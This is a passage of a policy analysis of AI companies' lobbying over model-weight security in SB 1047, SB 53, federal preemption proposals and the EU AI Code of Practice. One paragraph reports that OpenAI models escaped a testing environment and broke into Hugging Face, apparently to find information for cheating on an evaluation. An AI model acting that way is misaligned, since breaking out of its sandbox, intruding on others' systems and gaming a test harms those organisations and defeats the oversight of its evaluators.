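In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), OpenAI and six other companies promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The federal government could not penalise a company for breaking this promise. Three months later, President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI. It directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report how they protected their weights, but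 it did not set a standard for that protection. This requirement resembled the clause California later wrote into SB 53, except that companies reported to the government instead of the public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Kwon cited both documents as evidence of federal progress, along with three bills in Congress. As he described them, one would have given the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, another would have widened access to computing for research, and the third would have supported AI education. None of these aims involved securing model weights, so SB 1047 would have duplicated at most some reporting requirements.

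Kwon also cited Representative Zoe Lofgren, but her letter of 7 August first objected that the science was immature and did not argue that only Congress should act. In the letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published, she wrote that the bill tied companies to NIST guidance that "does not yet exist". This fits poorly with OpenAI's case, because it suggests that federal experts were not ready to take over either. Her objection, like Anthropic's similar one, also applies less to security than to tests for dangerous capabilities. Lofgren made the federal argument explicitly only after the veto, when she said in the House Science Committee Democrats' press release *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the issue "should be handled at the federal level" and that Congress and the administration were both moving.

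### Newsom's answer

California is central to this dispute because many of the developers are based there. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state. With no federal law in place, SB 1047 would have set a de facto national standard, according to Brice (2024) in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as its opponents had asked, but disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating AI's national-security implications. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided that it was based on evidence and science. He cited the AI Safety Institute's work on national-security risks as an example of the evidence he wanted, not as a reason for the state to withdraw.

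OpenAI asked that regulation of frontier models be left to the federal government. This request counts as not adopted, even though the bill OpenAI opposed failed, because Newsom signed a state law on the same subject the following year.

### OpenAI's 2025 proposal on compliance

OpenAI took a different approach to SB 53. On 11 August 2025, while the bill was before the Assembly, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) accepted that California might have requirements but proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it signed a framework such as the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had recently announced that it would sign the Code, and it had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),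 a federal body that tests AI models, evaluate its models.

The two options would have had very different effects on weight security. The Code demands far more than SB 53, so a company that followed it would have protected its weights at least as well as California could expect. But Lehane asked the state to recognise companies once they signed, whether or not they complied, and the AI Office would have checked their conduct instead of California. The public would also have seen less, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary.

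The federal option would have set no requirements for securing model weights. The agreement Lehane described covered testing what models can do in areas related to national security. A company could have satisfied California's weight-security clause by letting CAISI test whether its model helps with cyberattacks, even if the model's weights were stored on a poorly secured server.

SB 53 allows a much narrower form of recognition: the Office of Emergency Services can accept equivalent or stricter federal rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, describes this as a safe harbour for the law's standards in general. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) is more precise and limits it to incident reporting. A federal rule on securing weights would not by itself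 exempt a company from publicly describing its security practices in California.

| OpenAI's 2025 request | SB 53 as signed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Treat signing the EU Code as compliance | No recognition of foreign frameworks | Not adopted |
| Treat an agreement with a federal agency as compliance | Only designated federal laws, regulations or guidance count, and only for incident reporting | Not adopted |
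| Exempt smaller developers from demanding rules | Developers below $500 million in revenue have lighter duties | Partly adopted |

The committee had proposed a revenue threshold before Lehane wrote, so his letter cannot be its origin.

Lehane's strongest practical argument was about duplication, but OpenAI has since shown how to avoid most of it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the framework California requires and the public summary of the framework the Code requires. A company still has to check two sets of definitions, but it does not need separate security measures for its model weights.

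Newsom wants California to align its law with any federal standards that "maintain or exceed" the protections in SB 53.

### Attempts to override state law in 2025

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly lobbied for the ban, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Such a ban would probably have made SB 53's weight-security clause unenforceable without putting any federal duty in its place.

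In September 2025, Meta also began an effort to back state legislative candidates who shared its views on AI laws, according to CIO Dive. A policy manager at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the publication that Congress would find it harder to assemble a national framework as the patchwork of state laws became more entrenched.

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill that would require frontier developers to join a Department of Energy evaluation programme. As CIO Dive describes it, the programme would evaluate advanced models and collect information on the likelihood of adverse events. This requirement covers testing rather than the protection of model weights.

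In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and most of SB 53 took effect three weeks later. The White House (2026) also proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which was still a proposal in July 2026.

### OpenAI's federal blueprint

By 2026 OpenAI was presenting state laws as a model for Congress. Its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, calls this "reverse federalism", in which states converge on similar rules, Congress then writes them into federal law, and the federal law displaces state laws on the same risks.

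The blueprint contains the clearest weight-security requirement among the federal proposals, which is that companies "should implement cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights". The wording is close to the promise that OpenAI and others made to the White House in 2023, but the blueprint would make it law. It would also go further than SB 53 by requiring a company to protect its weights, not just describe how it does so. However, it does not specify which attackers companies must defend against or what level of protection they need, so Congress or a court would have to settle what counts as enough, as under SB 1047.

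Other parts of the blueprint would restore provisions that California dropped. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year, and assessors certified by CAISI would periodically review frontier model security, among other subjects. Companies would report unauthorised access to "sensitive model weights" even if nobody had been hurt. However, the reporting rule covers incidents "involving deployed models", so it might not apply if a spy copied a model before its launch, even though the security requirement most clearly protects models at that stage.

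In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that the main danger is that Congress could displace state laws at once, while the evaluation methods and qualified auditors that the federal system depends on would take years to develop. Until then, the country would have neither the state laws nor a working federal system. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", but that could mean when Congress passes it or when it works.

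This gap would be easier to avoid for weight security than for most of the blueprint. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, but security engineers already know how to restrict access to a file. Congress could copy SB 53's clause on weight security, add a duty to protect the weights, and let states keep enforcing their own laws until a federal agency was ready to take over.

Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic published a rival framework. Khan reports that it would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests, whereas OpenAI would let CAISI recommend changes but not stop a release. This difference matters less for theft than for other risks, because a thief can copy the weights before either evaluation begins.

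### From opposing state rules to asking for them

OpenAI still wanted states to keep out of security policy in July 2026. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned states against "mission creep" and wrote that they should not have to manage significant national-security risks. He wanted states to agree on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, but listed "strong security standards" as a subject for federal legislation.

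On 21 August 2026, exactly two years after Kwon's letter, OpenAI nevertheless published a post asking California to strengthen SB 53. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The previous month, OpenAI models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation.

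Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary. His concern applies little to SB 53's current weight-security clause, which exempts smaller companies, but it would matter more if legislators extended the new requirements to them.

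OpenAI's main call for federal law followed on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" before it adjourned. His list of requirements includes "stronger cybersecurity protections", with a reference to the June blueprint, but does not include weight security as a separate item. Until Congress acts, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum". He endorsed four more California bills, two on assessors and auditors, one on children's use of companion chatbots and one on screening orders for synthetic genes.

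Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the company lobbied against it in 2025. The 2025 letter does not name SB 53, but its proposal is hard to describe as support for the bill, because it would have let OpenAI satisfy much of any such law with commitments it had already made.

The incidents also changed what companies meant by security. The most detailed new rule in Lehane's September post would make developers notify an organisation when their models break into its systems during development or evaluation. SB 1047 and SB 53 were more concerned with intruders who get into a developer's systems. Some defences, such as isolated computers and close monitoring of network traffic, help against both threats. But a law written to address escaping models could easily leave out employees who sell copies of the weights, and monitoring the model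 itself would not catch them.

### Voluntary measures from the White House

The federal government still relies mostly on cooperation. According to Khan, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for reviewing models before release. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, according to EY. The clearinghouse could help AI companies and other users of the software, but it does not oblige developers to protect their model weights.

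On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could include weight security among its internal controls, but it would decide how strict to be. Unlike SB 53, the accord does not let the state penalise broken commitments.

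Congress had still not passed a federal framework when OpenAI made its September appeal, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted. Wiener's doubt in August 2024 that Congress would act has so far proved justified. He too has since looked beyond state law, joining the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois laws in September to ask companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

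### What a state can do against foreign spies

Kwon's argument is strongest when the thief works for a foreign government. California has no intelligence service to warn a company that another country has recruited one of the company's engineers. It cannot impose sanctions, and its Attorney General is unlikely to bring a foreign intelligence officer to court. Only the federal government can offer the help that RAND thought companies would probably need against the most capable countries.

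The state would also have trouble judging a company's defences against such attackers. To show that its protections were unreasonable, the Attorney General might need to know which methods a foreign service was using at the time, and much of that evidence could be classified. A federal regulator with cleared staff would be better placed to decide such a case.

But most protective measures take place inside the company. Encrypting weights, limiting who can copy them and checking access records do not require secret information, and they hinder both spies and criminals. California already requires companies to keep customers' personal data reasonably secure, even though foreign intelligence services steal such data too. A state rule on weights would work in much the same way.

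Federal agencies could help companies with security without Congress removing California's rules. An agency could brief a company's security team on a foreign threat while the state enforced a minimum standard. The case for preemption also depends on the claim that states' rules conflict or cost too much to follow together. That claim is plausible for reporting, where states set different deadlines and may each want their own form. It is weaker for protection, because a company that meets the strictest standard for guarding a file will normally meet the others. Protection rules would conflict only if two states prescribed incompatible technologies, and SB 1047 and SB 53 prescribed none.

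In areas where federal agencies have the advantage, they need to learn of a theft quickly. SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so California may have no report to pass on.

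## What the record shows about influence

A request influenced a law or code if the text would have been different without it. No one can observe what SB 1047 would have said without Anthropic's letter in the summer of 2024, so the evidence for influence is indirect. It is usually a dated request followed by matching words, an admission by someone who helped write the text, identical wording in several companies' papers, or privileged access to the drafters.

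### What each kind of evidence can prove

Dates are most useful for ruling out influence, because a letter cannot have caused a change that came before it. If the change came later, an exact or unusual match is stronger evidence of influence than a general one. After Andreessen Horowitz complained about SB 1047's shutdown duty, legislators added words that matched the complaint, which is fairly strong evidence. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline matches Anthropic's 2024 request, but this is weaker evidence because the AI Act already used the same period.

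The absence of a letter from the public record proves very little, because companies also make requests in meetings and phone calls, and legislative staff print only extracts of the letters they receive.

Drafters' own admissions are the best evidence of why a text changed. Wiener said in 2024 that he had accepted several of Anthropic's amendments, and Assembly staff wrote in 2025 that legislators had narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. Such statements rarely link a specific company to a specific clause. They can also be self-serving, since a legislator with a contested bill has reason to show that he listened to industry. Lobbyists' claims of success deserve more doubt because they have to justify their fees.

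Identical wording in two companies' papers shows that the companies worked together or copied from the same source, such as a trade association's template, if the passage is long or unusual enough to make coincidence unlikely. The phrase "overly prescriptive" in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper from the German lobby register, would not be enough, because opponents of almost any rule might use it. Even a proven common source shows only how the companies lobbied, not whether they influenced the drafters, who may have ignored them.

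Privileged access gives a company the opportunity to influence a text. In a private meeting, it can explain its objections at length and learn which points the drafters might give up, but the drafters may still change nothing.

### The April 2025 investigation

The main evidence on lobbying over the Code comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl published at the end of April 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics, so they were not neutral. They interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and analysed confidential lobby papers, including some that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states.

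The investigators found that model providers had much better access to the drafters than anyone else. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part and invited the providers among them to separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees, which implies a little over thirty in total. The European invitees included Mistral and the Finnish company Silo AI.

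The other 350 or so organisations took part in working groups and plenary meetings, where they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance through an online platform, and other participants voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, but sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said the organisers told the groups only minor changes were still possible. The AI Office had promised to send other participants minutes of the provider workshops. The investigation's sources said it did not, though accounts differ.

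Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes the reply of a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The claim about equal channels is hard to reconcile with the provider workshops, which the Commission itself had announced. Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true of the plenary meetings, but a company that also has its own meetings with the chairs has less need to be well represented there.

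There were reasons to give providers this access. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. Private meetings also make more sense for security than for most other subjects, because a company cannot safely explain the weak points in its defences to hundreds of people.

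### Discrimination and copyright

The investigation's strongest example concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that the drafters should move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the mandatory list of systemic risks to the optional one. The third draft did so, and a provider then had to consider the risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested that assessing such risks had suddenly become voluntary, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

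Influence is likely in this case because there was a specific request, a change that matched it, and signs of coordination and privileged access. The only missing evidence is an admission by the drafters. They may also have decided for their own reasons that discrimination depends mostly on how a customer uses a model, for instance in hiring, and should be covered by other parts of the AI Act.

On copyright, the second draft of the Code required providers to check the legal status of datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft only required providers to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about those datasets. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' groups, had told a Swedish ministry that copyright was the "make or break" chapter for the Code.

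None of the documented cases concerns protecting model weights. One source who worked on AI governance at a non-profit said the industry had pushed back on external evaluation and risk mitigation, but called this "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Weight security is part of risk mitigation, but the source did not mention it specifically.

Corporate Europe Observatory described a general pattern in which obligations in the second draft of the EU Code of Practice became encouragements in the third. Security mostly went the other way, because the third draft, published in March, tightened the required minimum. That draft contains no evidence that providers had won the argument over protecting model weights by then.

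The drafters removed SL3 between March and July 2025, a period that fell mostly after the investigation was published. Participants had sent their last comments by the end of March, and the chairs then finished the text in private. The largest change to the security commitment therefore came in the phase with the least public evidence.

The little evidence available comes mainly from critics. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the code. Nemitz had been a director at the Commission, and Oueslati worked at The Future Society, which had supported SB 1047. They cited no documents for this claim and did not mention weight security. Members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint.

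The day after the Code was published, Meta and Google said they wanted to study it in detail before deciding whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. They may not have seen the final wording, or they may equally have seen it and wanted to keep their options open.

### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The AI Office also hired a consortium to help run the process, made up of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told the investigators that the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Anyone summarising hundreds of submissions can give one objection a paragraph and leave out another.

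Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS, which were in the consortium that worked on the EU Code of Practice, all had commercial ties to model providers. In 2023 Microsoft chose Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, and in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code, it received a Microsoft partner award. Accenture, which works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, which paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Wavestone declined to say which tasks the consortium had carried out, citing its customers' privacy. Intellera and CEPS did not respond.

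The two campaign groups said they would file a complaint on 4 June 2025 with the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the groups said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the groups argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI. They also argued that the Commission's own tender conditions excluded bidders with conflicting interests that might harm their work.

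The legal case was uncertain. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that commercial ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He thought the ties could still be a political problem.

The complaint also referred to a 2020 case, probably the one over a contract the Commission gave to the investment company BlackRock. According to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been more vigilant in the BlackRock case*, then-Ombudsman Emily O'Reilly called it "questionable" for the Commission to conclude that it had no legal reason to exclude BlackRock. But she did not find maladministration.

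It is unclear how the complaint about the Code ended. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, which covers the Ombudsman's annual report for 2025, lists three ongoing inquiries into AI, none of them about the consultants. The Ombudsman closed one of the three, on differences between the AI Act and the Code in reporting energy consumption, in October 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

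The European Ombudsman recorded that, in the energy case, the Commission told the complainant, a member of the European Parliament, that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it. If so, a company that persuaded the Commission still needed the chairs to change the text. But the chairs knew that the Commission would judge the result, so its preferences probably mattered to them.

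A ruling that the Commission chose its consultants badly would not have shown that a consultant's summary affected any security measure.

### The US government and the missing signatures

In late April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome and pressing for a pause in the AI Act's implementation. The Commission confirmed receiving a letter opposing the Code. The letter arrived between the third draft and the final text, so it could have affected the removal of SL3. However, the reported objections were to the Code's overall burden. The US government also had an interest in keeping the weights of American models out of foreign hands, so it was unlikely to attack the Code's security requirements.

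Companies could also threaten not to sign the Code. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would stay out, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. One civil society representative told the investigators that the Commission wanted to concede only "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati argued that this gave companies too much power and that the Commission could adopt the Code without their signatures, making it the official standard for judging compliance.

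Drafters may have weakened the Code because they feared companies would not sign it. This explanation overlaps with lobbying, since the drafters could have been responding to a specific request or only guessing what companies wanted. The signatures are weak evidence about why the security requirements changed. Meta refused to sign both before and after the drafters dropped SL3, so that concession, if it was one, did not persuade Meta to sign. xAI accepted the safety and security chapter only after the fixed security level had been removed, and nobody knows whether xAI or the other signatories would have accepted the March version.

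### What the spending figures can show

Digital companies and their associations spent €151 million on lobbying in the EU in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, which cites a study of the EU's transparency register by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, puts the share of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million. These sums also cover lobbying on competition, online platforms and data protection, so they don't show how much the companies spent on the Code. They do show that the companies could afford to follow every working group, which some civil society organisations did with one or two people.

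California's disclosures pose a similar difficulty. Companies and associations that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports with the Secretary of State, giving their total payments and listing the bills they tried to influence. They don't have to divide the total among the bills. Suppose a company paid $200,000 in one quarter and listed 25 bills, including SB 53. It might have spent nearly all the money on SB 53 or made a single phone call about it. The report wouldn't show which, or whether anyone had mentioned weight security.

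Quarterly totals also don't show the order of events. SB 1047's July and August amendments, final votes and veto all fell between July and September 2024, so a payment in those months could have funded lobbying to narrow the shutdown duty or to persuade Newsom to veto the bill. SB 53 gained its weight-security clause, lost its audit requirement and became law within a single quarter of 2025.

Trade associations make it even harder to identify who wanted what. SOMO lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta as members of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed SB 1047 and wanted amendments to SB 53. Google and Meta do not appear on the Assembly privacy committee's lists of June 2024 and September 2025, and they may have agreed with everything the association wrote or with very little of it. An association's spending report does not settle the question, because it covers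 all of the association's lobbying.

### Changes that lobbying may not explain

Experts outside the companies had their own reasons to want some of the changes that companies welcomed. RAND, for example, had advised against using its security levels for compliance. Weighing the influence of such advice against that of the providers' requests would require the full set of submissions and a record of the workshops.

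Some limits may come from policies the companies already had. SB 53's phrase "unreleased model weights" also appears in the promises that seven of them made to the White House in 2023. Because the wording is identical, the law's phrase probably comes from those promises or from something derived from them.

Companies can influence a law without asking for anything while legislators are writing it. A promise they made two years earlier can become the obvious model for a clause, including the promise's limits. It is unclear whether the companies or White House officials chose the wording of the 2023 promises.

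Ordinary legislative compromise may explain other changes, because after one veto Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign. He may also have left a duty to protect weights out of SB 53 from the start because he expected opposition. But compromise with a governor can still reflect lobbying. OpenAI sent its August 2025 proposal on compliance to Newsom, and Newsom's staff could have passed on a company's objection as their own.

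These explanations apply differently to the main changes in the security provisions.

| Change | Evidence of lobbying | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 loses its examples of theft, June 2024 | No request in the letters that staff quoted | Staff edits to clarify the bill |
| SB 1047's shutdown duty covers only models a developer controls, August 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz's complaint seventeen days earlier | Wiener had claimed since July that the bill already meant this |
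| SB 53 drops general cybersecurity from the framework, summer 2025 | Staff credit opponents for simpler disclosures, but no quoted letter asks for this cut | Negotiations with the governor's office |
| SB 53 makes thefts reportable only after an injury, summer 2025 | Staff credit opponents, without naming any | Negotiations with the governor's office |
| The Code drops SL3, July 2025 | Providers' private access, and one industry paper asking for outcome-based measures | RAND's advice, the drafters' own preference for outcomes, and the wish for signatures |

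The most useful missing evidence on the two SB 53 changes would be documents that the governor's office and Wiener's staff exchanged in August and early September 2025. For the Code, it would be the chairs' working drafts from April to July. If one draft still contained SL3 shortly before a meeting with providers and the next did not, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than anything now public, though the chairs might have had another reason for the change.
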